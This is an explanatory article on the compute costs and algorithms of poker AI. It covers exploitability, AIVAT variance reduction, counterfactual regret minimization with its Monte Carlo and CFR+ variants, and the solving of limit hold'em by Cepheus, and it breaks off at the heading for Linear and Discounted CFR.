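# Compute reductions in poker AI, from counterfactual regret minimization to Pluribus

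## What must a poker program compute, and how are its cost and strength measured?

Computer poker is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to play poker, a game in which each player holds cards the others cannot see. Researchers have used it for decades to test reasoning with hidden information, and since 2006 they have entered their programs in an Annual Computer Poker Competition. Between 2007 and 2019, the programs advanced from solving simplified two-player games to beating professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus, which beat four professionals at the two-player game in 2017, used about 15 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour). But Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019, used only 12,400 core hours before play, according to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* by Brown and Sandholm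 (2019), who built both programs.

In hold'em, two players put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind (usually twice as large), and every player receives two private cards. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time, for four rounds in all. On each turn, a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the player who can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets per round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to everything they have left. Most research has dealt with the two-player form, called heads-up, but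 people mostly play no-limit at tables of six.

### Why a strategy has to cover every hand

Suppose one bet remains in a hand. The pot holds 100 chips, and a player may bet another 100. She has either the best possible hand or a worthless one, and her opponent cannot tell which. If she bets only with the best hand, he will learn to fold every time, and her best hand will earn only the 100 chips already in the pot. So she needs to bluff sometimes. When he calls, he risks 100 chips to win 200, so he breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff, since 1/3 × 200 = 2/3 × 100. He should always fold if she bluffs less often than that and always call if she bluffs more often, in which case each bluff loses her 100 chips and each strong hand earns her 200.

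The value of betting the best hand therefore lies anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, depending on what she would have done with cards she does not have. A chess program can search forward from the position on the board and ignore every other position, but a poker program that considered only its own two cards would go wrong. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) adds that the best play in one situation may depend on the strategy for situations that never came up in the hand.

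An information set, or infoset, is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart, given the cards and bets she has seen. In the two-player game, a player who has seen only her own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, or 990 once all five shared cards are on the table. She has to act the same way against all of them, so each infoset is one decision point. A strategy lists the probability of every legal action at every infoset.

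A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a publicly known sequence of cards and bets, including every hand the players might hold. Game theory textbooks use the word more narrowly, for a part that begins when no information is hidden from any player.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Programs for two-player poker usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. If the first player wins v per hand on average at equilibrium, the second wins −v. The second player cannot gain by switching to another strategy, so the first gets at least v whatever the second does. The rules may favor one seat, but players swap seats from hand to hand, so the advantages cancel and the equilibrium player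 at worst breaks even on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random, which only breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always picks rock. Poker gives opponents far more ways to make mistakes that lose chips against an equilibrium strategy, so in practice the equilibrium player wins.

With six players the argument fails, because the chips one opponent loses may go to another opponent instead of the equilibrium player. The definition also covers only one player deviating alone, whereas all five opponents may deviate at once. Brown and Sandholm illustrate a further problem, coordination, with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, so players who each work out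 an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding an equilibrium with three or more players either. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans consistently instead of finding an equilibrium.

Programs for large two-player games only approximate an equilibrium. Exploitability measures how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. To calculate it, one finds the best response, the counter-strategy that wins the most against the strategy being tested, and averages its winnings over the two seats. The usual unit is mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand. A player who folds every hand loses a big blind half the time and a small blind the other half, an average loss of 750 mbb/g. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*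 (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reports that strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) consider a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the program's strategy from an exact equilibrium. They assume an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which puts the threshold at an exploitability of about 1 mbb/g. Their program, Cepheus, met this standard in two-player limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

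### The size of the game

Published figures for two-player limit hold'em range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ decision points, or infosets, depending on whether equivalent suit combinations are counted separately. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 3.19 × 10¹⁴ infosets with them separate. Suits have no rank in poker, so until the shared cards appear, a pair of aces in hearts and spades is worth the same as one in clubs and diamonds. Merging such equivalent cases cuts the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169 and the whole game to 1.38 × 10¹³ infosets, about 23 times fewer, with no loss.

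| Two-player game | Infosets | After merging equivalent suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit, blinds of 1 and 2 dollars, 400 dollars each | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.00 × 10⁴⁶ |
| No-limit, blinds of 50 and 100 dollars, 20,000 dollars each | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

The figure of 10¹⁶¹ that people quote for no-limit is for the version in the last row, which the annual competition adopted in 2010. Players start with 200 big blinds in both no-limit versions here, but the larger stakes allow many more whole-dollar bets. This difference alone multiplies the count by more than 10¹¹³. Much of the count thus comes from distinctions such as that between bets of 99 and 101 dollars out of 20,000, which Johanson thought hardly worth making.

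### Three kinds of cost

A poker program uses computation before play, memory, and computation during play. Reporting only one of these can mislead, because a designer can often reduce one by increasing another. For example, computing a coarser strategy in advance saves memory but leaves more to compute during play.

The best-known compute figures are for computation before play. Cepheus ran on 200 machines with 24 cores each for 68.5 days, or 900 core years (roughly 7.9 million core hours). Memory is often the tighter limit. The standard method stores two numbers for every action at every infoset, which by Johanson's count takes 523 terabytes for limit hold'em, even after merging hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits. Bowling and colleagues reduced this to under 11 terabytes with lower precision and heavy compression, but still had to keep the data on disk. For the largest no-limit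 game, the same calculation gives about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), so no machine will ever store the full table. Computation during play is limited by how long opponents will wait. Pluribus spent between 1 and 33 seconds on each subgame, using two processors.

Machine learning researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. This works well for neural networks because the size of the network and the amount of data largely determine the amount of arithmetic. It suits the poker programs above less well, because they store their strategies in tables and spend their time walking through a tree of possible hands, looking up entries, drawing random numbers, and making small additions and comparisons. Some do hardly any floating-point arithmetic. Cepheus, for example, stored its values as whole numbers,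 as does at least one other variant of the standard method. Multiplying core hours by the chip's peak speed would give only an upper limit, possibly far above the amount of arithmetic the program did.

Compute is therefore measured in core hours, which anyone can read from a machine's log. But a core from 2019 does more in an hour than one from 2007, so comparisons across many years mix the effects of better methods and better chips.

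### Measuring strength

Exact exploitability would be the ideal measure, but for a long time nobody could compute it for a large game. A plain calculation for limit hold'em visits every state of the game, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues reduced this to 76 processor-days by organizing the calculation around the information both players can see, which let them reuse work done for one private hand for all the others. They then tested programs from the 2010 competition. Rockhopper had beaten Hyperborean by 3 mbb/g in their match, even though Rockhopper was exploitable for 300 mbb/g and Hyperborean for 135.

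For no-limit, researchers have only been able to compute a lower bound on exploitability. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built a simple opponent with access to the strategy under test. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands that the program might hold, updates these after every action, and picks the bet that would earn most if both sides then only checked or called to the end. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the simple opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The three best programs of the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb/g of one another. Every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested, including two of those three, would have lost less to a perfect opponent by folding every hand.

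A program that loses to a perfect opponent may still do well in real play, because a perfect opponent knows its whole strategy in advance and no one at a real table does. Matches measure how a program does against the opponents it actually meets. Programs can easily play millions of hands against each other, but the results are only relative, and A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by pitting every entrant against the same strong program.

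Matches against people convince outsiders most but are the least reliable statistically. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico and won by more than 90 mbb/g. That is a huge margin by professional standards, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance because outcomes in no-limit vary so much from hand to hand. In one set of tests the spread was about 13 big blinds per hand, which gives a margin of error of roughly 90 mbb/g either way over 80,000 hands.

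Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, found a way to take most of the luck out of such a score. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) starts from rough estimates of what each situation is worth and makes a correction wherever the odds of an event are known. Take a shared card that has one chance in four of helping the program. The estimates put the hand at +300 chips after a helpful card and −100 after any other, which averages zero. If the helpful card comes, AIVAT subtracts 300 from the program's result, and if it does not, AIVAT adds 100. Over many hands these corrections cancel, since 1/4 × (−300) + 3/4 × 100 = 0. In general:

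correction = average estimate before the event − estimate after the event

This averages zero even if the estimates are poor. Poor estimates leave more noise in the score, but they do not shift its average, so the score is unbiased.

Earlier methods had corrected for the luck of the cards in the same way. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, because the program's strategy gives their exact probabilities. It then averages over all the private hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely each was. This is valid because the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT cannot correct for human decisions because their probabilities are unknown. In tests on no-limit hold'em, it cut the standard deviation by 68 percent, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands to reach the same precision.

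Pluribus lost chips over its 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and came out ahead only after AIVAT was applied. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show how AIVAT could be abused. They fitted its estimates to the Pluribus hands after they were played, and could make all fourteen participants appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/g at once, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Researchers therefore have to choose the estimates before they see the data. Kim and Sandholm add that the original Pluribus result was correct.

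Measuring strength with fewer hands now saves money, since running a language model at the table costs 7 to 30 cents per hand, according to *AV-AIVAT* (2026). *PokerSkill* (2026) used AIVAT to get the same precision from 5,000 hands as from about 150,000 without it. At 30 cents a hand, that is 1,500 dollars instead of 45,000.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that better methods, rather than better hardware, reduce the computation needed for a given result. In two-player limit hold'em, researchers can hold the result fixed almost exactly by running two methods on the same game until both reach the same exploitability, then comparing core hours. In no-limit, they have to rely on match results and their margins of error. Libratus and Pluribus also played different games. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g against one opponent at a time and Pluribus by 48 against five, and these win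 rates can't be converted into each other. Both programs ran on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, so faster chips explain little of the drop from 15 million core hours for Libratus to 12,400 for Pluribus.

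## How does counterfactual regret minimization work?

Libratus and Pluribus computed their strategies with variants of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A program running CFR plays the game against itself many times, and after each time it shifts every decision towards the actions that would have earned more. CFR replaced linear programming, which needed too much memory for games close to the size of hold'em.

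### Linear programming over the game tree

A linear program finds the values of a set of variables that maximize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. The oldest way to solve a card game with a linear program is to list every plan each player could follow, where a plan fixes one action at every infoset. One player's plans form the rows of a table and the other's form the columns, and each cell holds the row player's average payoff for that pair of plans. The linear program then finds the mix of rows with the highest average payoff against whichever column is worst for that mix.

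This works for Kuhn poker, a toy game played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one more chip. If she bets, her opponent calls or folds. If she checks, he either checks too, and the higher card wins, or bets, and she calls or folds. Each player has six infosets with two actions at each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 plans, and the table is 64 by 64. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of infosets. Bowling and colleagues give the example of Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 infosets, which has more than 10⁸⁶ plans.

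The sequence form avoids listing plans. Romanovskii described it in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel turned it into an efficient algorithm in 1994. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities of those actions. In Kuhn poker, the first player has four variables when holding the queen: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. The first two must add up to 1, and the last two must add up to the value of "check". The three possible cards give 12 variables in total, compared with 64 rows in the table. When one player's variables are fixed, the expected payoff is a weighted sum of the other's, so linear programming still applies. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer built this algorithm into a system called Gala and found that its running time grew only as a small power of the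 size of the game tree.

Memory was then the main limit. According to Bowling and colleagues, efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of infosets. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, another research game, which has 3.94 million infosets after removing symmetries. Limit hold'em has about 3.5 million times as many, so by that scaling, solving it would take about 10¹³ times as much memory. Koller and Pfeffer had written in the 1990s that full-scale poker would probably never be solved.

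Researchers could still solve simplified versions of hold'em, and in 2003 Billings and colleagues used this approach to build the first program that played competitively. By 2007, several newer methods that improve a strategy step by step could solve games with 10¹⁰ states (a state, unlike an infoset, specifies both players' cards).

### Regret at a single decision

In CFR, each decision follows a rule called regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. A player's regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what she did earn. Suppose she plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so her regret for paper is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, so her regret for scissors is 1 − (−1)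 = 2. Her regret for rock, the action she took, is zero.

Regret matching makes the next probabilities proportional to these regrets, so in the second round she plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Say she picks scissors and her opponent picks rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. In the third round she plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/3.

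An opponent who knew the rule could calculate her probabilities for any round and exploit them. But if both players follow it in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium.

### From one decision to a whole hand

A program could in principle apply regret matching to poker by treating each complete plan as a single action, but it would then have to store a regret for every plan. In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, showed that storing a regret for each action at each infoset is enough, as long as the regrets have the right weights.

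Every infoset starts with equal probabilities for all its actions. On each iteration, the program goes through the game tree and calculates the counterfactual value of each infoset I for the player who acts there:

v(I) = sum over all situations h in I of (probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to h) × (player's average payoff from h onwards)

The probability in this formula leaves out the player's own earlier actions. The value is called "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if she had chosen every action that leads to I. If the probability of her own actions were included, an infoset that she currently avoids would have a value of zero whatever she did there, and the program could never learn that avoiding it was a mistake.

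The program also calculates v(I, a), the value if she always took action a at I and played the rest of the hand as before. The regret for a on iteration t, often called the instantaneous regret, is the difference:

rₜ(I, a) = vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)

The cumulative regret is the sum over all iterations so far:

R(I, a) = r₁(I, a) + r₂(I, a) + … + rₜ(I, a)

Regret matching then gives the strategy for the next iteration. Writing R⁺ for the cumulative regret if it is positive and zero otherwise,

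next probability of a at I = R⁺(I, a) / (sum of R⁺(I, b) over all actions b at I)

If no action has positive regret, they all get the same probability.

The output of CFR is the average strategy. At each infoset, the program averages the action probabilities from all iterations, weighting each iteration by the probability that the player's own actions would lead to that infoset. If a player always bet at her first decision in some iteration, that iteration gives no weight to her response to a bet after checking, because she never checked. The program stores two running totals for each action, one for regret and one for the average strategy. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of infosets rather than the square of that number.

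### One iteration of Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, for example, if the first player holds the queen, her opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. On the first iteration, both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

If she bets, he folds half the time and she wins 1 chip. The other half of the time, he calls, and she wins 2 chips against the jack or loses 2 against the king, which averages zero. Betting is therefore worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 chips.

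If she checks, he checks half the time, and the showdown for 1 chip averages zero. The other half of the time he bets. She then folds half the time and loses 1 chip, or calls and averages zero, so she loses an average of 0.5 chips when he bets. Checking is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = −0.25 chips.

She bets half the time and checks half the time, so her strategy is worth 0.125. Her regret is 0.5 − 0.125 = +0.375 for betting and −0.25 − 0.125 = −0.375 for checking. She holds the queen in one deal out of three, so the program multiplies both regrets by 1/3 and adds the results, +0.125 and −0.125, to its totals. Only betting has positive regret, so on the second iteration she always bets the queen.

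In equilibrium, she never bets the queen. A sensible opponent calls her bet with the king, which always wins, and folds the jack, which always loses. Betting the queen then wins 1 chip or loses 2, for an average of −0.5. Checking loses her at most a third of a chip on average if she responds well to his bets. Betting looked good only because her opponent was playing at random and often folded the king.

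He corrects this on the second iteration, when his regrets from the first make him always call with the king and always fold the jack. Betting the queen is now worth −0.5. Checking is worth 0, because he now bets with both the jack and the king after a check, and she always calls. Before the weight of 1/3 is applied, her regret on this iteration is 0 for betting, which is what she did, and +0.5 for checking. Her totals are now +0.375 for betting and −0.375 + 0.5 = +0.125 for checking, so she still bets the queen 75 percent of the time on the third iteration.

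CFR returns the average strategy because no single iteration's strategy is safe to use. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about the algorithm. But the average also preserves early mistakes. Over the first three iterations, she bets the queen with probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, which add up to 2.25. Even if she checked on every later iteration, the average strategy after 1,000 iterations would bet the queen 0.2 percent of the time. Later variants, such as CFR+ and discounted CFR, reduce the influence of these early iterations.

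### Why small regrets lead to an equilibrium

A player's overall regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than she did over all the iterations, against the same opposing strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this regret can't exceed the sum of the regrets at her infosets, counting only the largest positive regret among the actions at each one.

The proof works backwards from the end of the hand. At a player's last decision, she can improve only by choosing a different action there. At an earlier decision, she can gain at most what a different action there would bring, plus what she could gain at later decisions. Because she remembers her past actions, two different actions never lead to the same later infoset, so the sum counts each infoset only once.

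Suppose that both players' overall regret is at most e per iteration and that the first player earned v per hand on average. With any fixed strategy, she would have earned at most v + e against the strategies her opponent used, so she can earn at most v + e against their average. The game is zero-sum, so he earned −v, and by the same reasoning he can earn at most −v + e against her average strategy. She therefore earns at least v − e with it, whatever he does. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2e by switching. Like the guarantee for an exact equilibrium, this one holds only for two players.

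With regret matching, the cumulative regret at an infoset grows at most with the square root of the number of iterations, T, so the regret per iteration shrinks as 1/√T. Adding up over all infosets gives

overall regret per iteration ≤ D × N × √A / √T

where D is the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs, N is the number of infosets the player has and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. An error of e therefore takes on the order of 1/e² iterations. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

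In practice, CFR does far better than this guarantee. The largest game in the 2007 experiments had 57 million infosets, and CFR ran on it for 2 billion iterations. For those numbers, the formula gives a regret bound of more than 50,000 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds, equal to the big blind). This bound is uninformative because a player can lose at most 24 small bets in a hand of limit hold'em. The measured exploitability was about 0.002 small bets per hand.

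One reason for the gap is that the formula treats every infoset as if the cards always led to it, when the probabilities of all the possible cards add up to one for any sequence of bets. Zinkevich and colleagues used this fact to prove a tighter bound for poker that depends on the number of betting sequences, not the number of card groups. Distinguishing hands more finely therefore makes each iteration longer but doesn't raise the bound on the number of iterations.

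Bowling and colleagues note that a rival method of the time, based on Nesterov's excessive gap optimization technique, had a better theoretical convergence rate than CFR. But few competition entrants adopted it, because it was hard to combine with sampling and didn't work with some of the most useful ways of simplifying poker.

### Limit hold'em in 2007

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on simplified versions of two-player limit hold'em. They kept all the betting and put similar hands into groups, with five to ten groups on each of the four rounds. The largest version still had 1.65 × 10¹² states. A full pass would have been very slow, so on each iteration they drew one random sequence of card groups for each player and updated only the infosets consistent with those sequences. An iteration covered 18,496 states and 6,378 infosets. A single core of a 2.4 GHz AMD Opteron completed about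 750 iterations per second.

| Groups per round | Game states | Iterations | Hours | Processors | Exploitability within the simplified game (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 × 10⁹ | 100 million | 33 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.77 × 10¹⁰ | 200 million | 75 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 2.76 × 10¹¹ | 750 million | 261 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.65 × 10¹² | 2 billion | 326 | 4 | 2.2 |

The largest run took just under 14 days and used about 1,300 processor hours. It solved a game a hundred times larger than any solved by the earlier step-by-step methods, and about 10,000 times larger than any solved by linear programming. CFR solved the smallest game in 33 hours on one processor. That game was about as big as the previous record, which had taken many days of computing.

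Sampling made this possible. In its largest run, the program visited about 3.7 × 10¹³ states, only enough for 22 full passes over the game. After a tenth of the run, it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and the strategy was already exploitable for less than 13 mbb/g. Zinkevich and colleagues give a reason. If each player has Y possible sequences of card groups, there are about Y² pairs of sequences. Sampling one pair per iteration reduces the work per iteration by a factor of nearly Y², but raises the number of iterations needed only by a factor of about Y. With ten groups on each of four rounds, Y is 10,000, so each iteration takes up to 100 million times less work and the program needs about 10,000 times as many iterations, which reduces total work by a factor of about 10,000.

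The exploitability figures apply only within the simplified games, since nobody could yet calculate exploitability in full limit hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore also played matches in the full game. Solving larger games did produce stronger players, with the ten-group program beating the eight-group one by 6 mbb/g and the five-group one by 20 mbb/g. The ten-group program also beat PsOpti4, a program from the 2003 line of work, by 55 mbb/g. The eight-group program beat all four entrants in one event at the 2006 computer poker competition, by between 106 and 746 mbb/g.

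By 2012, researchers had used CFR on versions of limit hold'em with up to 3.8 × 10¹⁰ infosets, nearly 10,000 times as many as in Rhode Island hold'em.

### Sampling more than the cards

Drawing the cards at random helps only when the cards account for most of the game's size. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot et al., 2009) generalized the idea into a family of algorithms called Monte Carlo CFR, or MCCFR. On each iteration, MCCFR samples part of the tree and divides each payoff it finds by the probability of having sampled it, so an ending sampled one time in ten counts ten times. The sampled regrets equal the true ones on average, so the program still approaches an equilibrium, but the regrets from any one iteration may be far off.

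Versions of Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization differ in which events the program samples at random. In chance sampling, which the 2007 experiments used, the program samples the cards and then explores every action of both players. In external sampling, it samples the cards and the opponent's actions, and explores every action of the player whose regrets it is updating. In outcome sampling, it samples the cards and both players' actions, following a single hand from start to finish.

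The queen in Kuhn poker shows how sampling adds noise. With all play uniform, betting with the queen was worth exactly 0.5. Under external sampling, the program draws one opposing card and one response, then records +1 if the opponent folds (with either card), +2 if he calls with the jack and −2 if he calls with the king. These four cases are equally likely and average 0.5, but no single draw gives 0.5. Under outcome sampling, the program also draws the first player's action. Half the time she checks, and the program records zero for betting. It compensates by doubling the payoff when she bets, so the four cases become +2, +2, +4 and −4. The average is still 0.5, but the variance rises from 2.25 to 4.75.

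The difference is much greater in longer games. Under external sampling, the probability of drawing an ending equals the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions allow it, so the two cancel and no payoff gets a large multiplier. Lanctot and colleagues proved that external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR. By their formula, that factor is about 54 for a guarantee that holds with 95 percent confidence. But when both players make about equally many decisions, the work per iteration falls from the size of the tree to roughly its square root. For a tree with 100 million nodes, each iteration takes about 10,000 times less work.

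Outcome sampling has a weaker guarantee. Its bound on regret is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing the least likely ending, and that probability can be tiny in a long game. The program therefore has to try unlikely actions fairly often. Lanctot and colleagues got good results by choosing an action uniformly at random 60 percent of the time and following the current strategy otherwise. Outcome sampling also lets a program learn from hands against an opponent whose strategy it doesn't know, because it only needs to see what the opponent did.

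The comparison covered four games with between 22 million and 98 million nodes each. One-card poker is like Kuhn poker with a deck of 500 cards. Goofspiel is a bidding card game. In latent tic-tac-toe, each move stays hidden until after the opponent's next move. In Princess and Monster, one player hunts another on a small grid, and neither can see the other.

| Average time per iteration | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
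|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 28 s | 0.1 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Goofspiel | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 38 s | 70 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Princess and Monster | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.09 ms |

An iteration of external sampling was between about 500 and 280,000 times faster than one of full CFR. The speedup was largest in one-card poker, where most of the game tree consists of different deals.

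Reducing the compute per iteration only helps if the program doesn't need too many more iterations, so Lanctot and colleagues also counted how many nodes each method visited to reach a given exploitability. In Goofspiel, both sampling methods reached an exploitability of 0.5 after a few million nodes, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion, roughly a thousand times as many. The results were nearly the same when they measured elapsed time instead. External sampling beat full CFR in all four games, though not by much in latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the fastest method in Goofspiel but did worse than full CFR in latent tic-tac-toe. Lanctot and colleagues could not yet say which properties of a game favor one method over another.

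These games are all much smaller than hold'em, so the thousandfold saving doesn't carry over directly. But a full pass over no-limit hold'em is infeasible even after heavy simplification, and both Libratus and Pluribus used forms of MCCFR before play to compute their blueprints, which are rough strategies for the whole game.

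## How did later variants reach the same strategy with less work?

Sampling reduces the computation in each iteration of CFR. Most later variants instead reduce the number of iterations by changing how the program adds up regrets and averages its strategies. They don't change the game, so they are easy to compare.

### CFR+

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, replaced cumulative regret with a running total that cannot drop below zero:

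Qₜ(I, a) = max(Qₜ₋₁(I, a) + rₜ(I, a), 0)

The program then plays each action with a probability proportional to its Q. In plain CFR, an action that has done badly for a thousand iterations has a large negative regret, and the program doesn't play it again until that regret rises above zero. In CFR+, the action returns to play as soon as it does better than the current strategy.

In the Kuhn poker example, the queen's regret totals after one iteration were +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. The floor raises the checking total to zero. The regret for checking on the second iteration is +0.5, so the totals become 0.375 for betting and 0.5 for checking. On the third iteration the player bets the queen 43 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent under plain CFR.

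CFR+ also weights iteration t by t in the average strategy, or by t − d to ignore the first d iterations. With equal weights, early mistakes with the queen still made up 0.2 percent of the average strategy after 1,000 iterations. Weighting by t reduces that share to about 0.001 percent.

CFR+ also goes through the whole tree on every iteration instead of sampling, and it updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the strategy the first has just computed. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the gain from taking turns at one to two orders of magnitude.

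Tammelin compared CFR+ with a version of CFR that already updated the players in turn, so his figures exclude the gain from that change. In one-card poker with decks of various sizes, CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as CFR to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a bet per hand. The difference was similar in a no-limit hold'em subgame that began after the first betting round and allowed three bet sizes.

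Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, also counted iterations in games that consist of a single table of payoffs:

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with uneven payoffs | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games with 1,000 actions per player | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random games with 1,000 actions per player | 0.0001 | over 10,000 | 331 |

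In the random games, the speedup rose from sixfold to more than thirtyfold when the precision target became ten times stricter. "Ten times faster" is therefore a rough summary, since the speedup depends on both the game and the precision required.

The floor and the weights work best together. In Rhode Island hold'em, adding the floor to CFR improved its performance, and adding the weights as well improved it further, but adding the weights without the floor made performance worse.

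Tammelin and colleagues proved that the floor keeps the regret guarantee of ordinary regret matching, but does not improve it. Their partial explanation for the speedup is that the floor helps when the best action at an infoset keeps changing, as it does in self-play because the opponent's strategy keeps changing. Ordinary regret measures how far a player falls short of the best single action in hindsight. A stricter measure replaces that action with a plan that may switch actions k − 1 times. With the floor, regret against such a plan grows at most as k√T. Without it, regret can grow in proportion to T even if the plan switches only once.

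### Cepheus

CFR+ made it possible to solve two-player limit hold'em without grouping any hands that differ in value. The full game has about 360 times as many infosets as the largest version solved before. Cepheus made 1,579 passes over all of them, and each pass took 61 minutes on 4,800 processor cores. The total of 900 core years includes computing an average strategy, which Bowling and colleagues discarded because it was more exploitable than the current one.

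Memory was as much of an obstacle as time. Storing a regret and an average-strategy value for each action, at four bytes each, would have taken 262 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), but the finished program needed 10.9. Bowling and colleagues had noticed that under CFR+ the exploitability of the current strategy regularly approaches zero, so they could publish that strategy and drop the table of averages, which halved the memory needed. Compression by about 13 to 1 accounted for the rest of the reduction.

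The compression relied on CFR+ in two ways. Many of its totals are exactly zero, and zeros take almost no space to store. Each pass also updates every value, so the program could unpack a block of data, update all of it and repack it, whereas a sampling program would unpack the same block to change only a few entries. Tammelin and colleagues multiplied each regret by a scaling factor and dropped the fractional part. They sorted similar hands next to each other, predicted each value from the ones before it, and stored only the errors. Too much rounding can keep the strategy from becoming accurate enough. In Rhode Island hold'em, runs with four of the eleven scaling factors they tried did not reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

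"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" spread the work over 200 machines by splitting the game after the second betting round into 110,565 subgames, one for each combination of 63 betting sequences and 1,755 sets of shared cards. One machine handled the opening rounds and 199 handled the subgames. The machines exchanged only about 2 gigabytes per pass, and keeping the data on disk accounted for about 5 percent of the running time.

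Cepheus reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, just under the threshold for calling the game "essentially solved". The threshold assumes that a lifetime of play is 61 million hands. One hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g. One lifetime in 20 will fall at least 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.05 mbb/g, below expectation. Because Cepheus's exploitability is lower than that, even a perfect opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of ending a lifetime against it without a profit.

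A perfect opponent could win 37 mbb/g from the best earlier program and 106 mbb/g from the University of Alberta's 2011 competition entry, but the 2011 entry lost only 8 mbb/g when it played Cepheus. The main benefit of Cepheus's 900 core years of computation was a guarantee against perfect opponents, and a program that only has to beat people needs much less computation.

### Linear and Discounted CFR

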